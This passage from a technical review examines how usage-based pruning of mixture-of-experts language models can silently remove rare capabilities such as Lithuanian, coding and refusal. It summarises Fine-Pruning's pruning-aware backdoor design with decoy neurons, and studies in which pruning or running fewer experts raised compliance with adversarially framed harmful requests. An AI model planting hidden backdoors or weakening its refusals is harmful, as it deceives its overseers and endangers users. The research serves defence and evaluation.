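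Splitting the score by type of text makes this clearer. If *q*ₜ is the share of type *t* among the sample tokens that reach an expert, and *m*ₜ is the expert's mean contribution on that type, then

REAP = Σ *q*ₜ *m*ₜ, summed over the types *t*

Suppose an expert contributes 6 on Chinese tokens but only 0.3 on the English tokens that reach it, while a typical expert scores 1. With no Chinese in the sample, its score is 0.3. If 1% of the tokens that reach it are Chinese, the score rises only to 0.36, and Chinese tokens must make up about 12% for it to match the typical expert. Expert B in the earlier example ran only on its own special text, so the conditional average captured its full contribution. When an expert also receives a steady flow of unrelated tokens, they lower its average, and the training penalty on uneven use makes this common.

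This account of the Chinese failure is still the author's inference. runrunway ran no benchmark on the model and did not restore the deleted experts to see whether its Chinese recovered. Deleting 75% of the experts is also extreme. It removed 61.8% of the total importance score, and even English-language coding suffered. The model added statements that do nothing and sometimes made a file worse while trying to repair it. Another REAP-pruned version of Kimi K3, mlx-community's *Kimi K3 mlx reap160 2bit*, also produces correct code but degraded Chinese. However, it stores its weights in 2 bits, which could have caused the damage.

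A second release, runrunway's *Kimi-K3-REAP-448experts*, provides better evidence about the scores, though not about the model's ability in Chinese. It keeps half of the experts, and its author compared three rankings of them. Doubling the English sample from 0.70 to 1.42 million tokens changed 2.96% of the experts selected. Adding 0.50 million tokens of Chinese to the larger sample changed 9.63%, more than three times as many from less new text. Of the newly selected experts, 70% ran at least one and a half times as often on Chinese as on English.

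The selected experts accounted for 62.6% of the total importance score before the sample included Chinese text and 62.5% after. A developer who judged the quality of a cut by this figure would have seen almost no difference between the two samples. runrunway has not tested whether the new model can write Chinese.

### A controlled test with Lithuanian

Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tested the same explanation with milder pruning. They applied REAP to four models using English text, Lithuanian text or an equal mix, taken from either Wikipedia or European Parliament proceedings, which have the same content in both languages. With two levels of pruning, this gave 48 pruned models. Each answered the same 900 four-choice reading-comprehension questions in English and in Lithuanian.

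Pruning a quarter of the experts based on an English sample caused a median loss of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. The worst case was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, pruned on the English parliamentary text. Its English accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.3%, while its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly below chance.

Changing the sample from English to Lithuanian text reversed most of the damage. Across all the models and both levels of pruning, it raised Lithuanian accuracy by an average of 25.5 points and English accuracy by 2.5 points, although the models became slightly worse at predicting English text. This is much stronger evidence than the Kimi release, because the sample changed while the model, the scoring method and the number of deleted experts stayed the same.

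Routing records from the original models also fit the explanation. The experts removed at the 25% level using an English sample had handled 20.2% of the routing for Lithuanian text and 13.6% for English. With a Lithuanian sample, the removed experts had handled 12.2% for Lithuanian and 15.3% for English. Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that an expert important to Lithuanian receives only occasional English tokens during scoring, and is a minor choice for most of them. They call the evidence for this correlational because they did not restore individual experts.

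Even small traces of a language in the sample may help a pruned model keep its ability in that language. The same Qwen model kept 67.4% accuracy in Lithuanian when they pruned it on English Wikipedia, compared with 22.3% when they used English parliamentary text. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that Wikipedia articles contain foreign names and other non-English material that keep a few of the relevant experts in use. If so, the label "English" does not fully describe what a sample covers.

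### Evidence that English samples can be enough

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned gpt-oss-20b by keeping the set of experts that best reproduced each layer's output on a sample of only 64 texts by default, and tested it in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. With moderate pruning, the model pruned on English samples held up well in all seven languages. With heavier pruning, performance fell faster in the other languages than in English. Larger samples did not reliably improve the results.

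The two studies differ in model, scoring method and language, so they can't show which of these explains the disagreement. Language is a plausible explanation, because the seven languages are all widely used, whereas Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent large web crawl. Training has therefore done far less to make a model process Lithuanian with the same experts as English.

The tests used by Salim and colleagues may also be poor at revealing losses. In one comparison, the original model scored 0.563 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the pruned versions scored between 0.585 and 0.617. A test whose score rises when experts are deleted is weak evidence that nothing important was lost. The finding on sample size has a similar limit. Once a sample covers the common kinds of text, enlarging it should not change an average over common tasks much, but the larger sample can include a one-in-10,000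 request that the smaller one missed. Salim and colleagues recommend English as a first choice only if the developer then checks the pruned model in the target language.

### Web text or code

The sample's topic can matter as much as its language. Lasby and colleagues repeated their pruning experiments with two samples, one of programming exercises and one from C4, a collection of general web text. C4 is an especially poor guide to programming because its creators tried to keep out code by dropping every page that contained a curly bracket. The table shows the results with 25% of the experts deleted.

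| Model | Importance score | Coding, code sample | Coding, web sample | Multiple choice, code sample | Multiple choice, web sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original: coding 0.558, multiple choice 0.721) | Frequency | 0.553 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.709 |
| | REAP | 0.551 | 0.508 | 0.665 | 0.702 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B (original: 0.523 and 0.721) | Frequency | 0.464 | 0.127 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
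| | REAP | 0.512 | 0.133 | 0.667 | 0.694 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (original: 0.296 and 0.736) | Frequency | 0.252 | 0.220 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| | REAP | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.715 | 0.708 |

When use was measured on web text, pruning by frequency destroyed Qwen3's coding ability but hardly changed its multiple-choice score, much as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The code sample had the opposite effect, so the multiple-choice loss in the first table of results above evidently came mostly from measuring use on code.

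REAP protected coding ability in Qwen3 but barely helped in ERNIE, where the choice of sample mattered far more than the choice of score. The sample mattered least in Mixtral, which has only eight large experts per layer and runs two for each token. Each expert therefore probably handles a wide range of text, and few could be useful only for code.

One remedy is to combine samples. Lasby and colleagues also pruned Qwen3 using a mixture of programming, creative writing and mathematics, three times the size of each individual sample. REAP worked better with the mixture than the other methods did, but a sample devoted to one task still gave higher scores on that task. The number of experts to keep is fixed, so covering more tasks means removing some of the experts useful for each one. The mixture also includes only the kinds of text the developer thinks to add.

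### When the sample matches and the skill still suffers

Including the right kind of text in the sample does not guarantee that a capability will survive pruning. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned multilingual Llama 3 and Aya 23 models using samples in each of seven languages, including English and Swahili. These models have no separate experts. The researchers removed half of the individual weights with two standard methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, which both use the sample to estimate how much each weight matters.

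A sample in the target language consistently gave the lowest perplexity in that language, meaning the pruned model predicted its text best. Results on tasks such as reading comprehension and general knowledge were less consistent. The matching language gave the best score in 58.3% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 45.8% for Aya 23. Both figures are well above the 14% expected from choosing among seven languages at random, so matching helps, but it is often not the best choice.

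After pruning with SparseGPT, the 8-billion-weight Llama model had a perplexity of 14.9 on English text when the sample was English and 16.1 when it was Russian. But its accuracy in English reading comprehension was 60.5% with the English sample and 69.1% with the Russian one. A developer who chose the sample with the lower perplexity would have ended up with the model that was worse at reading comprehension.

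To find out why, Kurz and colleagues split the model's internal representations into a part that varies with the language and a part that all the languages share. Matching the sample to the language reduced the pruning error in the language-specific part but hardly changed it in the shared part, which they associate with knowledge and reasoning.

This result does not carry over directly to deleting experts. In a model without experts, almost any text uses almost every weight, so no part of the model corresponds to an expert that receives only stray tokens. The matching sample also made a large and reliable difference for Lithuanian. Still, the result means that a developer who adds a few Welsh texts to the sample cannot assume that the pruned model will reason well in Welsh.

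### Why logs misrepresent future requests

Logged traffic looks like the natural sample for a developer that already runs a service, since it shows what users ask. If future requests follow the same pattern, the developer can also use the log to estimate how much it leaves out. Suppose the developer sorts *n* logged requests into types, where type *i* has frequency *p*ᵢ. The expected number of types that appear exactly once is Σ *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that a new request belongs to a type missing from a log of *n* − 1 requests. So if 90 of 1,000 logged requests are the only one of their type, about 9% of new requests will be of types missing from the log. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

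The Good–Turing estimate, like the formula for absence, assumes that the log is a random sample of the requests the pruned model will receive. Seasonal use breaks that assumption. Suppose questions about a tax deadline make up one in 1,000 requests over a year but all arrive in January. If traffic is steady, they make up 12 in 1,000 requests that month, and a sample of 60 prompts from January has about an even chance of including one. A July log of any size contains none, so an estimate based on it doesn't account for them.

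New users cause the same problem, but less predictably. A company might prune its model on a year of English conversations and open a Lithuanian version of its website the next month. Logs also reflect what the product was good at. People who get poor answers in their own language tend to switch to English or leave, so their language is rarer in the log than among the people the company wants to serve. If the company loses more of those users after pruning and then prunes again using the new log, their language has even less influence the second time.

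Salim and colleagues describe a related difficulty in their own work, where the team does not know what the final requests will be and the data available for scoring is limited in size, subject and language. Privacy is one reason the data is limited. If a company removes medical or legal conversations from its logs before anyone may use them, the usage sample will lack those conversations too, even though users will keep asking medical and legal questions.

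Filters in front of the model have a similar effect on harmful requests. Suppose one in 1,000 incoming requests is harmful and a filter blocks 95% of these before they reach the model. Harmful requests then make up only about one in 20,000 of those in the model's log. A random sample of 5,666 logged conversations has a 75% chance of containing none, compared with 0.3% if the log included the blocked requests. The few that get through are probably better disguised, and the model's own refusal is the only remaining defence against them. If the company later publishes the pruned model, anyone can run it without the filter, and it will receive harmful requests of every kind, most of which the usage sample never contained.

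## Whether rare behaviour depends on rarely used parts

A capability can survive pruning even when it is missing from the usage sample, as Kimi-Linear's handling of long documents did. This can happen if ordinary requests use the same parts. Silent loss therefore requires premise 2, that some rarely exercised capabilities depend on parts the sample seldom uses.

### Three meanings of "rare"

A behaviour can be rare in three senses. It is rare in training if few training examples involve it, rare in requests if few users ask for it, and rarely activated if it depends on parts of the model that seldom run on the usage sample.

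A capability that is rare in training is often also rare in use and dependent on rarely activated parts of the model, but not always. Lithuanian is rare in training, yet a chatbot for a shop in Vilnius may be used almost entirely in Lithuanian. Mathematics is common in training but presumably almost absent from requests to a job-matching service. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* reports losses in arithmetic, which suggest that a skill can be common in both training and use and still rely on rarely activated parts.

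Whether a part is "rarely activated" also depends on the sample, since an expert that is rarely activated on English text may be activated often on Lithuanian. Premise 2 links rare activation to rarity in requests. Rarity in training matters indirectly, because it may affect whether a behaviour gets parts of its own. A model that has seen few examples of something may handle it with parts that serve other purposes, or its router may send the unusual tokens to an expert that does little else.

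### Backdoors in neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle

The clearest test of premise 2 comes from computer security. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) looked for ways to remove backdoors from a network that an untrusted company had trained for a customer. A backdoor is rare by design because the customer's own data contains no triggers.

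The study reproduced three known attacks. A network that recognised 1,283 people's faces identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person chosen by the attacker. A network that recognised spoken digits answered with the next digit up when it heard a noise pattern. A network that classified traffic signs misclassified a sign with a sticky note on it.

The defence was a very simple form of usage-based pruning. They ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer (a layer that detects visual or acoustic patterns), and deleted neurons starting with the least active. They stopped once accuracy on clean inputs dropped by more than 4%.

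| Task | Training data carrying the trigger | Backdoor success before pruning | Backdoor success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 14% of people | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 9% of recordings | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | half of images | 98% | 35% |

Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed nothing. The second removed neurons that responded only to triggered inputs, which disabled the backdoor. The third removed neurons that clean inputs needed. The backdoor's success rate fell sharply once pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point, so someone who did not know the trigger could not have told when the drop happened.

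If the backdoor had been a useful ability, such as recognising a rare road sign, its removal would have been a silent loss that satisfied all four premises. But the backdoors were rare only in requests. They made up between 9% and 50% of the training data, far more than any naturally rare skill would, so the networks had plenty of examples from which to develop dedicated neurons.

### When rare and common behaviour share neurons

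Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg then took the attacker's side and designed a backdoor to survive pruning. The attacker

1. trains the network on clean data;
2. deletes the neurons that clean inputs leave dormant;
3. trains the smaller network on data that includes triggered examples, so that the backdoor has to use the same neurons as the normal task;
4. puts the deleted neurons back, adjusted so that they stay dormant.

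The restored neurons act as decoys, because a defender who deletes the least active neurons removes them first and leaves the backdoor alone.

Before any pruning, these networks were as accurate on clean inputs as the earlier ones, and the backdoors worked as well, except that success on traffic signs was 90% instead of 99%. But pruning could no longer remove the backdoors without a large loss of clean accuracy. On faces, the backdoor stopped working only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On spoken digits, reducing the backdoor's success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell while the backdoor kept working.

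The experiments therefore support premise 2 but also limit it. In the first set, ordinary training put much of the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs did not use, even though nothing in the training required this separation. In the second set, networks of the same design performed both tasks about equally well with shared neurons, so rare behaviour does not need its own parts. The two sets differed in how much spare capacity the network had when it learned the backdoor, which suggests that separation is more likely in a model with many neurons or experts to spare.

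A backdoor is also unusually arbitrary. Learning to recognise faces doesn't help a network learn that one pair of sunglasses means one particular person. Answering in Welsh, by contrast, draws on facts and reasoning that the model also uses in English, so more of that skill should be shared.

Sharing parts has its own drawback if the developer trains the model further. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested fine-tuning (brief extra training on clean data) with and without pruning first. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

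| Task | Type of backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning alone hardly affected the ordinary traffic-sign backdoor. Training adjusts a neuron only if some training input activates it, so clean data leaves dormant neurons unchanged. When the backdoor shared its neurons with the normal task, the same training changed those neurons and weakened the backdoor. Recovery training on ordinary text after pruning could also weaken a useful capability that shares parts with other tasks, whereas a capability with its own parts is at risk from the pruning itself.

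### How separate skills are in a language model

The networks in *Fine-Pruning* were small by current standards, and the pruning affected one layer. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for similar separation in six mixture-of-experts language models. They collected chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and gave each neuron inside each expert an importance score for each kind of text:

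*I* = ‖*w*‖ √( Σ (*g*(*x*) *a*(*x*))² ), summed over the tokens *x* of that kind

Here *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation, *g*(*x*) is the gate weight of its expert, and *w* holds the weights through which the neuron affects the expert's output.

They then took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two separate samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Two random selections would share about 6%. Multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same material shared only 35% on average, so the form of a task mattered as well as its subject. This may help explain why the pruned job-matching model lost its output format when the usage sample contained no answers.

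Different kinds of text depend on partly different neurons, but the experts are not divided by subject. Only 28–40% of the neurons in a typical set appeared in no other set. Although 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of these exclusive neurons, the same experts also held neurons for other kinds of text. An expert that matters for medicine is therefore usually used for other text too, which may be enough to keep it from being pruned. The study covered only subjects that are common in training, so it leaves open whether a rare subject would be as distinct.

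Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, tested separability by deleting experts. They had GPT-OSS-20B translate passages from English into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. They scored each expert by its average gate weight over all tokens, counting zero whenever the router did not choose it, and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. They kept more experts in layers where routing for a foreign language differed most from routing for English.

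The table gives the quality of translation between English and five other languages on xCOMET, an automatic score from 0 to 1.

| Experts deleted | Recovery training | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.942 |
| 50% | None | 0.930 |
| 62.5% | None | 0.896 |
| 68.75% | None | 0.859 |
| 75% | 10,000 examples | 0.902 |
| 87.5% | 10,000 examples | 0.871 |

Half the experts were almost irrelevant to translation. Deleting experts at random did much more damage than deleting these, and deleting the highest-scoring experts did even more, so translation evidently depends on a particular subset.

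The subset was much the same for each language. When Martin and colleagues chose experts separately for each language, keeping eight of 32 per layer, the sets for two languages had about six experts in common per layer, where random choice would give two. This is an overlap of about 0.6, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Three of the five languages in the table (Russian, Spanish and Mandarin) were not in the usage sample, yet translation held up almost as well for them. This agrees with the finding by Salim and colleagues that English samples can be enough for widely used languages, and it is a reason not to expect every language to have its own experts. The Lithuanian results suggest that less common languages may be different.

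Translation can therefore be separated from much of the rest of the model, which premise 2 requires. Premise 2 also requires that ordinary text seldom uses the experts that translation needs, and the experiment did not test this. Martin and colleagues describe the experts they kept as "workhorses" that run often and contribute a little each time. With half the experts removed from GPT-OSS, their score preserved translation better than REAP did (0.864 against 0.801, averaged over both directions of translation). If these experts also serve ordinary English, pruning on an English sample would keep them. They tested only translation, so the study also does not show which abilities the deleted half supported.

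### Where refusal sits

In most traffic, models rarely need to refuse harmful requests, but losing that ability would matter more than losing most skills. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, recorded which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B used for harmful requests. Both models used a much narrower set of experts for these than for general requests. Fewer than 7% of the experts most used for safety were also among those most used for writing code. Sun and colleagues regard this concentration as a weakness, and their method, MESA, retrains the model to spread safety behaviour over more experts.

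To test the concentration, they switched off the five or ten experts that harmful requests used most. In most settings, this made the model less safe than switching off the same number at random. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any set of prompts will depend more on the experts it uses most than on randomly chosen ones. A better comparison would have been to switch off experts that are used just as much on harmful requests but are also used heavily on everything else.

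The risk of pruning these experts depends mainly on how often they run on ordinary text. Sun and colleagues ranked all experts by use on a mixture of safety and general data, and the main safety experts came at the top. Half of that mixture came from a safety dataset, so these experts may rank lower on ordinary text. Suppose an expert runs on 40% of tokens in harmful requests and 2% of other tokens. In an equal mixture it runs on 21% of tokens, more than three times the average for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If harmful requests supply one token in 1,000, it runs on 2.04%, about a third of the average, and pruning by frequency would probably delete it.

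Another of their results counts against premise 2 more directly. The experts used least on general data were still at the bottom of the ranking for the mixture. If refusal had depended on experts that are idle on ordinary text, adding an equal amount of safety data should have moved them up. So in these two models, the experts that pruning on general text would delete first were not the ones that harmful requests relied on. But heavier pruning would also remove moderately used experts, which could include some of the safety experts, and the ranking does not measure how much an expert contributes when it runs.

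Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found less sign of concentration in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images and has no experts. To find the components behind its refusals, they ran it on a harmless input, saved each component's output, and inserted the saved outputs one at a time into a run on a matching harmful input. They counted a component as important for safety if inserting its saved output changed the model's preference between words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and words that begin an answer, such as "Sure".

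They labelled the top 30 components safety-critical and pruned half the weights in them. For comparison, they also pruned half the weights in random sets of 30 components, in the 51 remaining components, and in the projector alone. The projector, which passes image information to the language model, had ranked first for safety.

| Components pruned | Coherent refusals | Incoherent output | Harmful answers |
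|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 safety-critical | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 at random (mean of ten trials) | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| 51 others | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

Pruning the supposed safety components did no more harm than pruning random ones, and pruning the rest of the model reduced refusals further. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread along a pathway through the middle layers. If that is right, refusal in this model does not depend on a small set of parts, and premise 2 is false for this case.

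The test has several weaknesses. A random set of 30 out of 81 components includes about 11 of the safety-critical ones, so the two conditions were less different than their names suggest. The set of 51 is larger, so pruning it should do more damage whatever it contains. Each component is also very large, typically a layer's whole attention mechanism or feed-forward network, and the pruning method, Wanda, keeps the weights with the most effect on its usage sample. A few neurons important for refusal could therefore have survived inside every component.

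The two studies are compatible because a mixture-of-experts router can concentrate a behaviour in a way that a model without experts cannot. They also show that finding parts associated with a behaviour is not enough to predict what deleting them will do.

### Pruned image classifiers

Premise 2 can also be tested by checking whether pruned models lose more rare behaviour than common behaviour, as they should if rare behaviour tends to depend on parts that pruning removes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, are often cited for the view that this happens. They studied image classifiers, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned by gradually removing the weights closest to zero during training, rather than by how much each part was used.

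Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, so the researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared the groups. A class counted as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. An image counted as affected if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned ones.

| Weights removed | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Share of test images affected | Overall accuracy |
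|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.7% |
| 30% | 68 | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 170 | 4.4% | 75.9% |
| 70% | 372 | 6.1% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 637 | 10.3% | 72.6% |

At 50% pruning, overall accuracy fell by less than one point, but in 170 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change. A 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. The number flagged at 30% pruning is close to that, while the numbers at the other pruning levels are well above it. Some of the affected classes gained accuracy, but the losses were larger on average, so pruning concentrated the damage in certain classes.

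Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms the "long tail" of less frequent cases. Their evidence that the affected images were infrequent came from 85 volunteers, who examined 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others; 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%; and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. These traits make an image difficult or ambiguous, but not necessarily rare. Unpruned networks correctly classified only about 40% of the images affected at 90% pruning, so many of the changed answers were probably close calls.

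In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues measured rarity in training directly. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set and blond women 14%. After the networks had lost 95% of their weights, again by magnitude pruning during training, the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for women. They link the difference to how rare blond men are in the data.

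But a false positive here is a non-blond man whom the network labels blond, and non-blond men are not rare in the data. Recognising blond men is what was rare in training, and the paper's other error rates allow a comparison of that ability.

| Group | Share of training set | Recognised as blond before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.85% | 37.4% | 32.1% |
| Blond women | 14% | 80.9% | 73.2% |

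Recognition fell by 5.3 points for blond men, the rare group, and by 7.7 points for blond women, the common group. In proportion to their earlier ability, however, the networks lost more on blond men, keeping 86% of their ability to recognise them compared with 90% for blond women. The experiment gives only weak support to the claim that rare cases lose most, and the result depends on how the loss is measured.

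### Common and obscure facts

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found what looks like the opposite result in language models. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it and asked each version factual questions from two sets. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, which they divided into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Head-to-Tail has about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic work and general knowledge, also divided into three groups by popularity.

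Retention is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's. A model that goes from 40% to 30% on popular facts and from 10% to 9% on obscure ones has retained 75% of its accuracy on the former and 90% on the latter. Retention was higher for the least popular facts than for the most popular ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model, method and strength of compression on PopQA, and in 82 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. When half the individual weights were removed, retention of the least popular PopQA facts was 16.5 to 28.4 points above overall retention. Accuracy itself generally remained higher on popular facts.

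The methods included four kinds of quantization and several kinds of pruning. Magnitude pruning ignores use, while Wanda, SparseGPT and ShortGPT are usage-based. ShortGPT deletes the whole layers that change their input least, and a related method, also usage-based, combines measured activity with weight size and layer position. The samples were small, at 32 passages of web text with at most 512 tokens each. None of the three models has experts that could go unused on most text, so the study shows how usage-based pruning affects obscure facts but not what happens when a developer deletes parts that seldom run.

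Part of the advantage for obscure facts may come from guessing. Some PopQA questions, such as which sport a person plays, have a few common answers that a model can guess without knowing the person. Suppose the original model answers 46 of 100 popular questions and 16 of 100 obscure ones correctly, with ten lucky guesses in each group. If pruning destroys half the real knowledge in both groups and doesn't affect the guesses, the scores become 28 and 13. Retention is then 61% for popular facts and 81% for obscure ones, even though both groups lost the same share of real knowledge. Selection also contributes, because an obscure fact that a small model can recall at all may be one it learned unusually well, while popular facts include many that it only just knows.

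### Whether the two results conflict

The findings of Hooker and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues are compatible, because "rare" means different things in them. The ImageNet result concerns difficult images, the blond-hair result a small group in the training data, and the PopQA result subjects with few page views. Those subjects are probably rare in the training data too, but page views do not measure that.

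The timing of pruning could also produce a real difference. Hooker and colleagues pruned during training, so the networks kept learning as they lost weights. Common examples dominate the training objective, so training a network with less capacity might keep it accurate on common cases but make it less accurate on rare ones. Wu and colleagues pruned finished models and did not train them further, so the remaining weights could not shift from obscure facts to popular ones. Neither group varied the timing, so this explanation is untested.

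Neither study traced which parts of the model the rare items used. The results on obscure facts count against a general rule that whatever is rare is lost first, at least in models without experts. They don't rule out silent loss in mixture-of-experts models, where a rare capability can depend on an expert that seldom runs. Lithuanian seems to depend on such an expert, while refusal mostly seems not to in the two models that Sun and colleagues examined.

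## Refusals under pruning

Sun and colleagues' rankings suggest that refusal does not depend on the least used experts in two models. Even if this is true of other models, refusal remains the hardest case for usage-based pruning. Harmful requests are a small share of traffic, so usage samples seldom contain them, and losing the ability to refuse can do more damage than many ordinary errors.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and pruning raises the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 2% to 10%. Harmful answers rise from 20 to 100 a day, but the outcome changes for only 0.008% of all requests. A random test set of 10,000 requests would contain about ten harmful ones and, on average, fewer than one of the new failures. Most ordinary errors waste a user's time, whereas a single harmful answer can help someone commit a crime.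 People who want such answers also try many wordings and share those that work, so they may soon find a weakness that ordinary traffic would rarely expose.

### Counting refusals

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, that the model refuses. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero but is useless.

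Pruned models can also produce output that is neither a refusal nor an answer. Elluru and colleagues pruned increasing shares of the weights in LLaVA-v1.6-13B and tested it on 420 inputs with harmful content in either the text or the image. A second language model judged whether each output refused the request and whether it was coherent. The last column below gives the share of coherent outputs that were harmful.

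| Weights removed | Coherent refusals | Incoherent output | Harmful answers | Harmful share of coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 61% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 62% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 67% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 72% |

Up to 30% pruning, refusals declined slowly, and harmful answers and incoherent output each replaced about half of those lost. Between 30% and 50%, more of the model's output became incoherent. Refusals and harmful answers both became less common, but a larger share of the coherent outputs was harmful. A developer who counted only harmful answers would wrongly conclude that the heavier pruning had made the model safer.

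Many studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". They count any output without such a phrase as compliance, even gibberish, so this method can exaggerate the harm from heavy pruning. It can also miss real refusals. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) found that their program had overlooked refusals with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses. After they fixed this, the program agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 responses.

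### Refusal with fewer experts per token

The most thorough test of refusal in mixture-of-experts models concerns a method related to pruning. Some operators speed up a model by running fewer experts for each token, for example three instead of four. Every expert stays in memory and can still run on other tokens, so the results apply to pruning only by analogy.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with about two thirds of the usual experts running, a setting that earlier work had recommended because it kept 98.8% of accuracy on average. Each model received the same 472 harmful requests from two public benchmarks before and after the change. Each request came in three forms: plain, with added text that discouraged refusal, and with added text that dictated how the answer should begin. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, labelled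 the answers.

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, because the GPU's rounding depends on which requests it processes together. To measure this noise, the researchers ran seven of the original models four more times with the requests in a different order. Up to 12.5% of the labels changed between runs, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the harmful compliance rate never moved by more than 2.75 points.

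The table shows the results for requests with text that discouraged refusal, along with the change in accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Model | Experts per token | Harmful compliance, original | Change (points) | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 | −0.6 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 | −1.8 |
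| Qwen2-57B | 6 of 8 | 45.3% | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| Ling-lite | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4 of 6 | 37.5% | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 | −1.8 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 | −0.8 |

The three largest increases and the decreases for Qwen3 and Moonlight are statistically significant. The other four models did not change significantly. The drop in MMLU accuracy did not predict which models would be affected, since Qwen1.5 had the largest rise in harmful compliance and one of the smallest drops in accuracy. Lost accuracy does not explain the rise, because a 4-bit quantized version of Qwen1.5 lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its harmful compliance rate fell by 8.5 points.

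An ordinary refusal test could also have missed the problem. Qwen1.5 answered 7.6% of the 472 requests in their plain form both before and after the change. On XSTest, a set of harmless and harmful requests without adversarial framing, its refusals of harmful requests fell only from 97.0% to 95.5%, and its over-refusal rate from 24.0% to 18.8%. Only adversarial requests showed that its refusals had become easier to overcome. The effect also depended on the kind of framing. DeepSeek-V2-Lite became 13.1 points more compliant when the added text was a role play, but showed no significant change when the text dictated the opening of the answer.

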